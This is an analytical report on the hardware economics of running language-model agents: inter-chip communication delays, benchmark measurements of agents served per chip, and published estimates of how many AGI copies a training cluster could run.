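If exchanges took no time, doubling the chips in a tensor-parallel instance would halve the time per step indefinitely. Erdil starts with a simple model of what happens when they do take time. It assumes four exchanges per layer, and a delay for each that grows with the square root of the number of chips, starting from about one microsecond for a message between neighbours. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and short contexts, the model gives these results:

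| H100s in the instance | Time to read the weights | Delay from exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | about 160 |

A hundred chips are no better than eight here, even if cost doesn't matter. The best number of chips rises with the size of the model, because there is more reading to divide among them. In the same calculation, it is 11 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 79 for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

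The delay depends on the number of layers, and larger models have more of them. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which fits the rule closely. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 400 tokens a second. Scaling from that speed, the rule predicts about 36 tokens a second for a dense model with a trillion parameters on the Nvidia hardware and software of that time.

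Faster memory therefore speeds up generation only modestly. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time between tokens by at most 20% when contexts are short.

Later measurements confirm that the exchanges take up a good part of each step, though the share varies. Mirzaei and Mitra put it at 30–40% of decode time. In *SiFAR* (2026), engineers skipped the exchanges altogether, which makes the output useless but shows how much faster the model would run without them. A model with 8 billion parameters ran 18% faster on two chips and 43% faster on eight. One with 397 billion ran only 21% faster on eight, as expected when each chip has more to read between exchanges. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports that the exchanges take up to 19% of decode time on eight chips, even when the network switches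 do part of the adding.

### Fast racks and on-chip memory

Until recently, Nvidia's fastest links joined only the eight chips inside one server. According to Erdil, an H100 can read 450 gigabytes a second from chips in its own server, but only 50 from chips in another. Exchanges between servers also take about 10 microseconds longer each time the number of servers doubles. Nvidia's NVL72 racks put 72 chips on one fast network, so an instance can be nine times as large before it needs slower links.

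The software has improved too. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, measured all-reduces in one of these racks, a GB200 NVL72. For very small messages between four chips, Nvidia's older method took 11 microseconds. For much of that time, each chip was waiting for a signal that all the others were ready. Their version drops this signal and takes 2.37 microseconds. They calculate that the hardware can't go below 1.4 microseconds, however many chips take part. When they tried the method on Llama 3.1 70B, the time between tokens fell by only 8.7%, because with four chips, reading weights still takes up most of each step. The gain should be larger for an instance that spans the whole rack.

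Because decode involves many small messages, Ma and Patterson want network designers to favor low latency over bandwidth, the opposite of what training needs.

Some companies initially avoided external memory. Groq built processors that keep the weights on the chip itself and read them at up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times the H100's bandwidth. But in 2024, Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips, which Erdil attributes to delays between chips. Each Groq processor holds only about 230 megabytes, so a model whose weights take up half a terabyte would fill some 2,200 of them, and every agent with 10 gigabytes of context would need another 43. According to Ma and Patterson, both Groq and Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, later had to add external memory because language models outgrew what their chips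 could hold.

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast a model could run on chips with ordinary memory if exchanges between the chips were fast. They modelled chips with 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and assumed that an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in small groups and 1.5 in large ones. On those assumptions, Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, would write 86 tokens a second for one user on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. They conclude that 128 chips would beat 8 even if each exchange took 10 microseconds.

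Erdil's full model gives a very different result for the same Llama model, a top speed of 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s. Most of the difference comes from the communication delay each model assumes. Erdil assumes that starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, plus more for every additional chip and server, while Davies and colleagues use a fixed time and leave out software overhead. Measurements by Shen and colleagues fall between the two. They show that 6.8 microseconds is now too high for small messages within a rack, but their hardware minimum of 1.4 microseconds is seven times the 0.2 that Davies and colleagues assume for small groups.

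### A trillion parameters on one rack

These limits affect how many agents can run. For example, a hypothetical dense model with 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each has 0.5 terabytes of weights. It runs on a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with a total of 20.7 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Each agent has 10 gigabytes of KV cache.

The weights leave 20.2 terabytes of memory free, enough for about 2,020 agents. To generate one token for each agent, the chips read everything in memory, which takes 36 milliseconds, so each agent writes about 28 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take only about 12 milliseconds at the rack's peak 8-bit speed, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. With only 50 agents, the chips read 0.5 terabytes of weights and 0.5 terabytes of caches, which takes 1.7 milliseconds. Each agent could then write 576 tokens a second if exchanges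 between chips took no time, or 365 if they added 1 millisecond per token.

| Agents on the rack | Tokens per second each, no delay | Tokens per second each, 1 ms delay | Total tokens per second, 1 ms delay | Chips per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,020 | 28 | 27 | 54,700 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 105 | 95 | 47,400 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 230 | 187 | 37,500 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 576 | 365 | 18,300 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1,129 | 530 | 530 | 72 |

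Going from 2,020 agents to 50 makes each one more than 13 times as fast but cuts the rack's total output by two thirds (by about half if there were no delay). The rack costs the same per hour either way, so each token costs three times as much. Going only as far as 500 agents adds little to the cost per token, because each agent works three and a half times as fast as on a full rack and total output falls by only 13%. Going from 50 agents to one makes each token far more expensive, because the remaining agent speeds up by less than 50%.

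A model needs to run at 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep up with a person on METR's software tasks. With the 1-millisecond delay, this rack could run about 1,950 agents at 28 tokens a second but fewer than 100 at 280. The number of human-speed agents it could run therefore varies by a factor of 20, depending on how many tokens the model needs to do the work a person does in an hour.

The delay is the least certain number in the example. One millisecond fits a model with 100 layers, two exchanges per layer and 5 microseconds per exchange. If each exchange took the 2.37 microseconds that Shen and colleagues achieved, the 50 agents would get about 450 tokens a second each, although their messages would be larger than those in that test and so somewhat slower. Erdil's assumptions, which describe H100s and 2024 software, give a delay of almost 8 milliseconds even with the rack treated as a single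 server. The 50 agents would then get only about 100 tokens a second each. On the full rack, the same delay would reduce the speed only from 28 to 23 tokens a second, because reading memory takes much longer than the delay. Uncertainty about the delay therefore matters for estimates of fast agents but barely affects estimates of how many slow agents a rack can hold.

The example also uses the advertised bandwidth. Erdil assumes chips sustain 75% of it in practice, which would bring the full rack down to about 20 tokens a second and the group of 50 to about 300.

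Changing the size of each agent's context would change how many agents fit in the rack, but not how fast each one runs when the rack is full. Reading all 20.7 terabytes takes 36 milliseconds no matter what is stored there. If each agent had 60 gigabytes of context, enough for a million tokens in DeepSeek-V3's compact format, about 340 would fit, and each would still write 28 tokens a second. The corresponding limit for a full H100 is the 42 tokens a second mentioned earlier. Nvidia has increased memory faster than bandwidth since the H100, so a full machine now holds more agents and runs each more slowly.

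Eight chips are enough to run this model, so an operator could also divide the rack into nine instances of eight chips each. Every instance would then store its own set of weights, which leaves room for 1,620 agents in all instead of 2,020. With only a few agents, dividing the rack would reduce speed much more than capacity. If 50 agents were spread over the nine instances, each would get about 115 tokens a second before delays, compared with 576 when all 72 chips work together.

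If the model were a mixture of experts that used one expert in 32, the 50 agents would still read about 80% of the expert weights at every step. The agents' speed would rise only from 365 to about 390 tokens a second, assuming all the weights are expert weights. The full rack would be no faster, since it would still read the same bytes.

### Epoch AI's model of speed and cost

Companies that sell access to models face the same choice as the owner of this rack, and their prices and speeds can be used to check the theory. For a given language model design and type of chip, Erdil's full model searches many combinations of instance size, batch size and parallelism for the cheapest way to reach each speed. It also includes the time needed to send the data itself over the network, which the simple version leaves out.

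This addition changes the result considerably. In the simple version, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest, a result Erdil calls unrealistic. In a large batch, many copies share each reading of the weights, but the chips also have to exchange numbers for every copy in every layer. To serve each copy faster, the operator has to shrink the batch, and the chips then do less useful work for each byte they read.

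To predict which speed a company will choose, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to a power of the speed at which it arrives. A power of about 3 matched the offers on the market in 2024. The table shows results with a power of 4, for H100s at $2 an hour and short contexts. The last column divides the size of the instance by the number of copies it serves.

| Model | Top speed, tokens per second | Economical speed, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | H100s in the instance | Copies served | H100s per copy |
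|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 (from an unofficial description) | 106 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 0.47 |

Even a GPT-4 setup that uses 100 chips works out to less than half an H100 per copy. DeepSeek-V3 has two thirds more parameters than the largest Llama model, but it runs almost twice as fast at a lower cost per token because it activates so few of its weights for each token. Achieving this requires a much larger instance, so someone with only eight chips would not see the benefit.

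These figures leave out the long contexts that agents need. For Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context, Erdil calculates that the time spent reading KV caches costs $6.06 per million tokens, before any other costs. This cost should be about six times lower for DeepSeek-V3 because its cache is smaller.

The model agrees well with the market, but this agreement is not as independent as it may seem. Erdil says that no constant in the model was fitted to the data, yet the power of 3 was chosen to match market data. For Llama 3 70B, the leading provider was also faster at its price than the model allowed. Adding speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead, removed the conflict, and Erdil concludes that the provider must have been using it or something similar. He acknowledges in a note that better communication software could also explain the provider's speed. Shen and colleagues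 make this alternative more plausible by showing how much time the standard software was wasting.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, tested how batching affects cost by running Mixtral 8x7B, a small mixture of experts, on two H100s and varying how often requests arrived. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. For another model the difference was 36-fold. The tests used small models and short prompts and didn't cover the whole range between the cheapest service and the fastest, but they confirm that an underused machine is very expensive per token. Costs taken from a busy commercial service therefore don't apply to a laboratory that runs a handful of copies of an early AGI on its own hardware.

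### Guessing ahead, and separate machines for prefill

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step of the large model, even though each token depends on the one before. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single step, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written every token itself.

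In Erdil's tests with Llama models, the large model typically accepted between 70% and 90% of guesses. At an 80% acceptance rate, with four guesses at a time, his formula gives about three tokens per step of the large model. Running the small model also takes time, so the real gain is lower. He estimates that, at the same cost per token, the method makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter model. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it should help less on a machine whose batches already keep the arithmetic units busy.

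Operators can also run prefill and decode on different machines, so that prefill doesn't hold up decode. If the model on the example rack stored context as compactly as DeepSeek-V3, each agent's 10 gigabytes would hold 167,000 tokens. At half its peak arithmetic speed, the rack would take about two seconds to process that much text, leaving aside the extra arithmetic for attention. Doing this for all 2,020 agents would take more than an hour, during which the rack could write very little.

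One group of servers can process the prompts (prefill) and send the finished KV caches to a second group that generates the responses (decode). Each group can then use the batch sizes and parallelism that suit its work. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigned ten times as many servers to decode as to prefill when it deployed DeepSeek-V3. Agents may need a different balance because they read so much. Zhao and Liu expect agents' long tool descriptions and repeated exchanges with other programs to increase prefill's share of the work, and they think operators should separate the two phases by default.

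## Measured tests of how many agents a machine can serve

In 2026 several organisations began loading real machines with simulated agents to see how many each machine could serve. These tests need fewer assumptions than a calculation because the measured result already includes the effects of delays between chips, sustained bandwidth and software quality. But each result applies only to one model, one kind of work (mostly programming) and one standard of service.

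### How agent work differs from chat

Older tests sent a machine unrelated requests of a fixed size, typically 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. According to NVIDIA, SemiAnalysis has moved the fixed-length test in its InferenceX suite to "maintenance mode" because such requests no longer resemble most real traffic.

SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's sessions with coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out what requests agents send. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a collection of more than 8,000 sessions, with 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens, which cost over $3 million to produce. In the 393 published sessions, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output.

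The input is so long because an agent works in many short turns. It opens a file, runs a program or changes a few lines of code, and each time it sends the model the whole session history plus anything new. If the KV cache for that history is still in memory, the chips need to process only the new part. Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the input can come from cache. At 95%, the chips process about 7,000 tokens for a median request instead of 142,000.

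An agent's cache takes up memory while the agent waits for its tools. In the published sessions, the median wait was 3.84 seconds. At 60 tokens a second, a 444-token reply takes about 7 seconds to write, so an agent with these median figures would spend about a third of its time waiting. When HBM fills up, the operator can move caches to the server's ordinary memory, or delete them and recompute them later from the history. In one test that Quilici and colleagues cite, the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds to reload from ordinary memory and about 2.5 seconds to recompute.

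In about 44% of the sessions, the agent also started at least one subagent, a helper with a fresh context that typically worked for a couple of minutes. Subagents arrive in bursts and have little in the cache, so they can push the contexts of waiting agents out of it.

An agent also uses more of the hardware as it works. NVIDIA (2026) charts 230 sessions from the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark. The median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, though few sessions lasted that long. A machine with room for 100 agents at the start of their tasks might have room for only 15 near the end.

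### Agents per chip and per megawatt

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) comes closest to measuring how many agents a machine can serve. The company, which tests AI models and hardware, recorded agents as they fixed problems in public code repositories. Its benchmark replays these sessions, which last up to 200 turns, on the machine under test. The average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, less than a fifth of the AgentX median, so an "agent" in this test needs much less memory than one in AgentX.

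For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the test has three levels of service:

| Speed for each agent | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens a second | 3 seconds |

To pass, three quarters of all requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must meet the limit on waiting time. The test doubles the number of agents until the machine misses a target, then searches between the last number that passed and the first that failed to find the largest number that passes. The slowest speed level is below the 28 tokens a second that GPT-5 would need to keep up with a person on even the least token-intensive of METR's software tasks.

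Operators may use their production methods, including cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill. Artificial Analysis checks output accuracy so that nobody can gain speed by making the model worse.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives figures that NVIDIA published from the first round, in June 2026. The Hopper generation of chips includes the H100 and H200, and the next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300 and GB300. The last two rows are calculated from the first.

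| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 NVL72 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Chips per agent | 0.017 | 0.71 |
| Agents on a full machine | 4,140 (72 chips) | 11 (8 chips) |

A stricter level of service would lower these counts, and a looser one would raise them.

The GB300 serves 41 times as many agents per chip as the H200, with only about 2.3 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. Memory capacity explains much of the gap. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take up 0.8 terabytes of the 1.13 terabytes on a server of eight H200s, which leaves about 41 gigabytes per chip for contexts. One instance spread over a whole GB300 rack leaves 276 gigabytes per chip, nearly seven times as much. Consistent with this, Quilici and colleagues found in AgentX that the H200 could compete with newer chips on performance per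 dollar when it served few agents, but fell far behind at high loads because it ran out of high-bandwidth memory.

Part of the gap may come from tuning. NVIDIA's engineers prepared the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis prepared the H200 setup and warns that it may have more room for improvement. The same warning applies to its results for AMD's MI355X.

The per-megawatt figures are too high for planning a data centre because they count only the power that the GPUs and their memory draw, leaving out cooling, networking and ordinary processors. The test also excludes the work of running the agents' tools, which Artificial Analysis plans to add. It measures machines at their limit, but a company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour will have idle ones at night. Multiplying agents per chip by the number of chips a company owns therefore gives its peak capacity, which can be well above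 the average number of agents at work.

### What AgentX adds

AgentX 1.0, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026 as part of the third version of InferenceX, replays the Claude Code sessions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published recordings keep the length of each request, the parts it shares with earlier requests, the subagents and the timing, but omit all prompts, code and tool output. The replay software fills in the missing text with tokens from unrelated code. No simulated agent finishes a task, so AgentX measures the load that agents put on a machine but does not measure whether they would succeed.

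Each one-hour run starts with the sessions partly complete and their contexts loaded. The engineers repeat it with different numbers of sessions, which gives a curve of speed against load instead of a single maximum.

How many agents a machine can serve depends heavily on its memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once on eight B300s and found 91% of the input in HBM. With 196 sessions on eight B200s, only 73% was in HBM, and the system had to fetch nearly 20% from the servers' ordinary memory. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but the B300 machine had room for twice as much context (43 million tokens compared with 22 million) because the weights take up the same 0.8 terabytes on both machines, which leaves all the extra memory for contexts. Both machines had room for about 112,000 tokens per session.

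That works out to 48 sessions per chip on the B300 and about 25 on the B200. Neither figure is the most sessions a chip could run while meeting a speed target, so the B300's 48 is not directly comparable with the GB300's 57.5 in AA-AgentPerf.

SemiAnalysis also publishes the total throughput of each chip at several speeds. These are the AgentX results for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, from SemiAnalysis for the B300 and from SemiAnalysis for the GB300:

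| Machine | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 93 | 19,984 |
| B300 | 168 | 8,669 |
| B300 | 244 | 6,287 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 152 | 15,727 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 213 | 10,166 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 274 | 3,637 |

On the GB300, running each agent 80% faster cuts total throughput by 77%. This loss is much steeper than in the worked example of a trillion-parameter model, where going from 28 tokens a second per agent to several hundred cut throughput by about two thirds. The rack's fast network helps at high speeds, since the GB300 has higher throughput at 213 tokens a second per agent than the B300 has at 168.

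On these rough figures, each agent would need more than one GB300. A throughput as large as 15,727 tokens a second per chip almost certainly includes input, most of it from cache. A median AgentX request has about 320 tokens of input for each token of output, and at that ratio the chip writes only 49 tokens a second. One agent gets 152 tokens a second while it is writing, and averages about 66 with a median wait for tools after each median reply. Dividing 15,727 by 152 would give 103 agents per chip, but that is right only if the throughput counts output alone.

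Software changes have affected the results as much as a new generation of chips might. AMD's serving software originally kept the wrong parts of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cache. After a fix, the share of input it found in cache rose from 5.6% to 96% on the same sessions. Optimisations released around 21 August 2026 put NVIDIA's B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X, which had previously matched it in performance per dollar. A benchmark result for a new model therefore probably underestimates what the same machine can do a few months later.

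Higher throughput can also come with worse service. One change to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues consider anything over 5 to 10 seconds borderline for live use. They also describe a fault that a test of speed alone would not have detected, in which the software put parts of the cache in the wrong place and the model retrieved only 2 of 128 facts planted in a long context.

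### A larger model

Early AGI may be larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a better stand-in for the largest models. SemiAnalysis believes K3 is in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3's weights don't fit on a server of eight B200s, so a single copy needs more than one such server.

MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry association MLCommons, tested Kimi K3 on coding and office tasks in November 2026. The benchmark compares the model's tool calls with reference answers, and a separate test checks that it can still solve programming problems. NVIDIA compares its GB300 with its newer Vera Rubin chips at an average speed of at least 50 tokens a second for each user:

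| Kimi K3 | GB300 | Vera Rubin (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Average speed for each user, tokens a second | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Total output, tokens a second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| 90% of first tokens arrive within | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Chips per request | 1 | 0.03 |

MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the one for Vera Rubin.

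The GB300 serves one request per chip here, compared with 57.5 agents per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro in AA-AgentPerf. Kimi K3 has only 1.75 times as many parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference. The contexts here are also longer, and 50 tokens a second may be close to the fastest this setup can run the model, in which case a slightly lower target would allow many more requests. The software was also immature. In August, Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 ran badly on several machines because engineers had not yet adapted the serving programs to it.

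The first users of an early AGI would probably be in a similar position, running a new and very large model on software that nobody has had time to tune. Running 10,000 agents would take 10,000 chips on the GB300 figures and about 174 on the AA-AgentPerf figures. Both tests used the same chip and took place within six months of each other, and neither figure accounts for a more capable model that reasons for longer before it acts.

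### Epoch AI's index for the world's chips

Nobody can run these tests on every type of chip in use. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index instead predicts what each type should be able to do (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context in cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. This is a heavier load than the average in AA-AgentPerf or the median in AgentX. The index also accounts for whether a chip supports low-precision numbers. By this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s.

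Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The 90% range for the 4.6-fold figure, 4.2 to 5.1, reflects uncertainty about how many chips companies shipped and of which types, but not about whether the index is right. Blackwell chips caused most of the difference between the two growth rates. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the capacity to serve agents but 50% of the arithmetic capacity.

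Epoch AI compared the index with real performance for Kimi K3 on the GB300 and found that actual throughput was about half the prediction. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would be unchanged, but any count of agents based on the index would be double the true number. If older chips fell short by more, the true growth would be greater than 4.6-fold.

The benchmarks suggest that the index is a poor guide to how many more agents an operator can run after replacing old chips with new ones. The index puts the difference between the H200 and the GB300 at eightfold, but AA-AgentPerf found a 41-fold difference. For the step from GB300 to Vera Rubin, the index gives about 2.2-fold, while the MLPerf results for Kimi K3 differ by a factor of 32 per chip. Differences in tuning and speed targets inflate both measured gaps, so they don't show that the index is wrong by that much.

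Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales kept growing at that rate, growth in total capacity would gradually fall from 4.6-fold a year towards 3.3-fold. The change from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large, and the index predicts a much smaller gain from the next generation.

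## Estimates from reusing the training cluster

Benchmarks show how many agents fit on a chip, but the total number of agents also depends on how many chips the developer has. The developer of an early AGI would have at least the chips used to train it. Training takes far more arithmetic than running one copy, so several writers have concluded that the developer could run an enormous number of copies as soon as training ended.

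### Why the size of the model cancels out

To train a dense model, chips pass each token of the training text forwards through the model, at about 2 operations per parameter. They then work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. Running the model needs only the forward pass:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

computing speed for one copy = 2 × parameters × tokens per second

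Dividing the training compute by the length of the training run gives the cluster's working speed. Dividing that by the speed one copy needs gives the number of copies:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

The number of parameters cancels out because a model ten times as large needs ten times as many chips to train in the same time, and each copy needs ten times as much arithmetic to run. The same holds for a mixture of experts if one counts active parameters for both training and inference.

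Suppose a developer takes 90 days to train a model on 15 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama 3. The cluster processes 1.9 million tokens a second during training. It could process 5.8 million a second when only running the model, provided the chips use as much of their arithmetic capacity as they do in training. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

The cluster can run more copies only if the model is trained on more data, the training run is shorter or each copy runs more slowly. Developers have often used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule that makes the data grow with the square root of training compute. Under that rule, a cluster used for a training run 100 times as large could run ten times as many copies.

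### The published counts

The idea was already part of Ajeya Cotra's work on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. She told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she was trying to estimate the cost of training a single model that would transform the world if many copies were deployed everywhere. Karnofsky used her estimates to calculate the number of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The training compute would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each, which he put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, from a blog by Cotra and Kelsey Piper, similarly claims that a lab whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce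 100,000-fold.

Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy comes from estimates based on the brain and is a tenth of Cotra's central figure. A language model would probably need more. A developer using 10³⁰ FLOP and 20 training tokens per parameter would train a model with about 90 trillion parameters, and each copy would use 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to write 10 tokens a second. The compute used for training could then run 17 million copies for a year, instead of 300 million.

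In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt started from GPT-3, whose training took as much computation as running it for 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, his figure for human thought, that is about 3,400 years of work. For 2030 he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 33,000 times as large as GPT-3's. The square-root rule raises the years of work 180-fold, and correcting for GPT-3 being four times too large for its compute brings the total to 2.5 million. He lowered this to 1.8 million years because developers may run short of text, with an interquartile range of 400,000 to 10 million. If training took 1.2 years, the cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

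He also writes that the copies could do all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months by running at five times human speed. This is true only if the training run lasted 2.4 months. A cluster that took 1.2 years to train the model would also need 1.2 years to do the work, because running half as many copies twice as fast doesn't add computing power.

A 2024 estimate uses measured speeds instead of the formula. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the writer devrandom noted that one H100 could produce 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, and that Meta had trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. Devrandom allotted 40 tokens a second to each copy and calculated that the cluster could run 1.6 million copies. A reader pointed out that the calculation had divided by 30; dividing by 40 gives 1.2 million.

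The speed is reasonable for short contexts, since it is almost the same as Erdil calculated for an economical setup with the same model. The pairing of model and cluster is less reasonable, because 24,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model, which is a better match for a cluster of that size. If throughput falls in proportion to the number of parameters, the cluster could run about 210,000 copies of the larger model. Devrandom assumes that the ratio for the 70-billion-parameter model would hold for an AGI, but developers usually take longer than eight days to train their most capable system.

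Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most quoted estimate. He wrote in 2024 that a developer could use its training resources to run "millions of instances" of a powerful AI at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he said matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. He repeats the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He based the speed on models that took perhaps 20 seconds to write a page, or about 33 tokens a second if a page has 500 words. By the formula, a cluster could run even one million copies at that speed only if it could train the model on 86 trillion tokens in 90 days, or do an equivalent amount of other training in that time. This is nearly six times the data in the example, which is possible for a large developer but well above what the Llama 3 figures would support.

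### How the assumed running cost changes the answer

Other forecasters differ mainly over how the cost of running a model will change as models improve. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, calculated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 tokens a second on the chips that trained it. He assumed each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would allow ten times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected better algorithms to keep the cost per token roughly flat, and thought there might be 100 million human equivalents.

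The choice greatly changes the estimate for a single future cluster. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days would require a cluster that sustains 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The table shows how many copies this cluster could run at 5 tokens a second, about the speed of silent reading.

| Assumption about running cost | Copies |
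|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 21,000 |
| Each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain | 23 million |
| Cost per token grows with the square root of training compute | 57 million |
| Cost per token stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4, 10¹² FLOP | 4.6 billion |

The formula helps to choose among these estimates, because each assumption about language models implies an amount of training data. The lowest estimate implies that a 2030 model would train on only 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, although Llama 3 already used 50 times that number. The highest implies about 67 quadrillion tokens, more than three times the top of Epoch AI's range for the data available by 2030. The square-root rule implies around 800 trillion, which is within that range. Tens of millions is therefore the most defensible estimate for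 a cluster of that size, assuming a copy running at reading speed does a person's work.

### What the formula leaves out

That last condition is doubtful, and so is the assumption that chips are used as fully when running a model as when training it. Erdil estimates that chips use only a third to a fifth as much of their arithmetic capacity when generating text as when processing it in bulk, as they do in training. This would reduce the 580,000 copies in the example to between 120,000 and 190,000.

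Memory may reduce the number further, and here model size doesn't cancel. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters in the example would take about 29,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Dividing their memory among 580,000 copies gives each copy 4 gigabytes, before storing any weights. A model with 100 billion parameters needs a tenth as many chips to train, which leaves 0.4 gigabytes per copy. Smaller models store less data per token of context, but usually not ten times less. If every agent on the larger cluster used 10 gigabytes of memory for context, fewer than 230,000 would fit.

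The same test cuts devrandom's count to an eighth. Meta's cluster, arranged as 3,000 eight-chip servers with one set of 16-bit weights on each server, would have room for 150,000 contexts of 10 gigabytes. An H100 can read its whole memory 42 times a second, so the 150,000 copies would each run at about 40 tokens a second, the speed devrandom wanted.

Reasoning models also write a great deal of text that no reader needs. GPT-5 would need to generate 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep pace with a person on METR's software tasks. At those speeds, the example cluster's 5.8 million tokens a second would support between 21,000 and 207,000 human-speed workers, even if its chips were as busy as in training. If the chips were only a quarter as busy, the cluster would support between 5,000 and 52,000. This is still a large workforce for a company that trained its model on 29,000 chips, but far below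 580,000.

Reinforcement learning raises the estimate. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so the chips spend much of their time generating text. In Steinhardt's example, the model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each problem, and an average of five are good enough to learn from. Each token it learns from then takes as much computation as running the model for 8.4 tokens, instead of 3. With 8.4 in the formula, the example gives 1.6 million copies.

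The extra copies come from a larger cluster, since the developer needs 2.8 times as many chips to finish in the same 90 days. The developer can now use computing power to make a model more capable without adding parameters, which keeps the computation per token low. But the training often teaches the model to reason for longer, so each task takes more tokens. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger. The developer could find out before training ended, because a cluster doing reinforcement learning already runs thousands of copies on realistic tasks.

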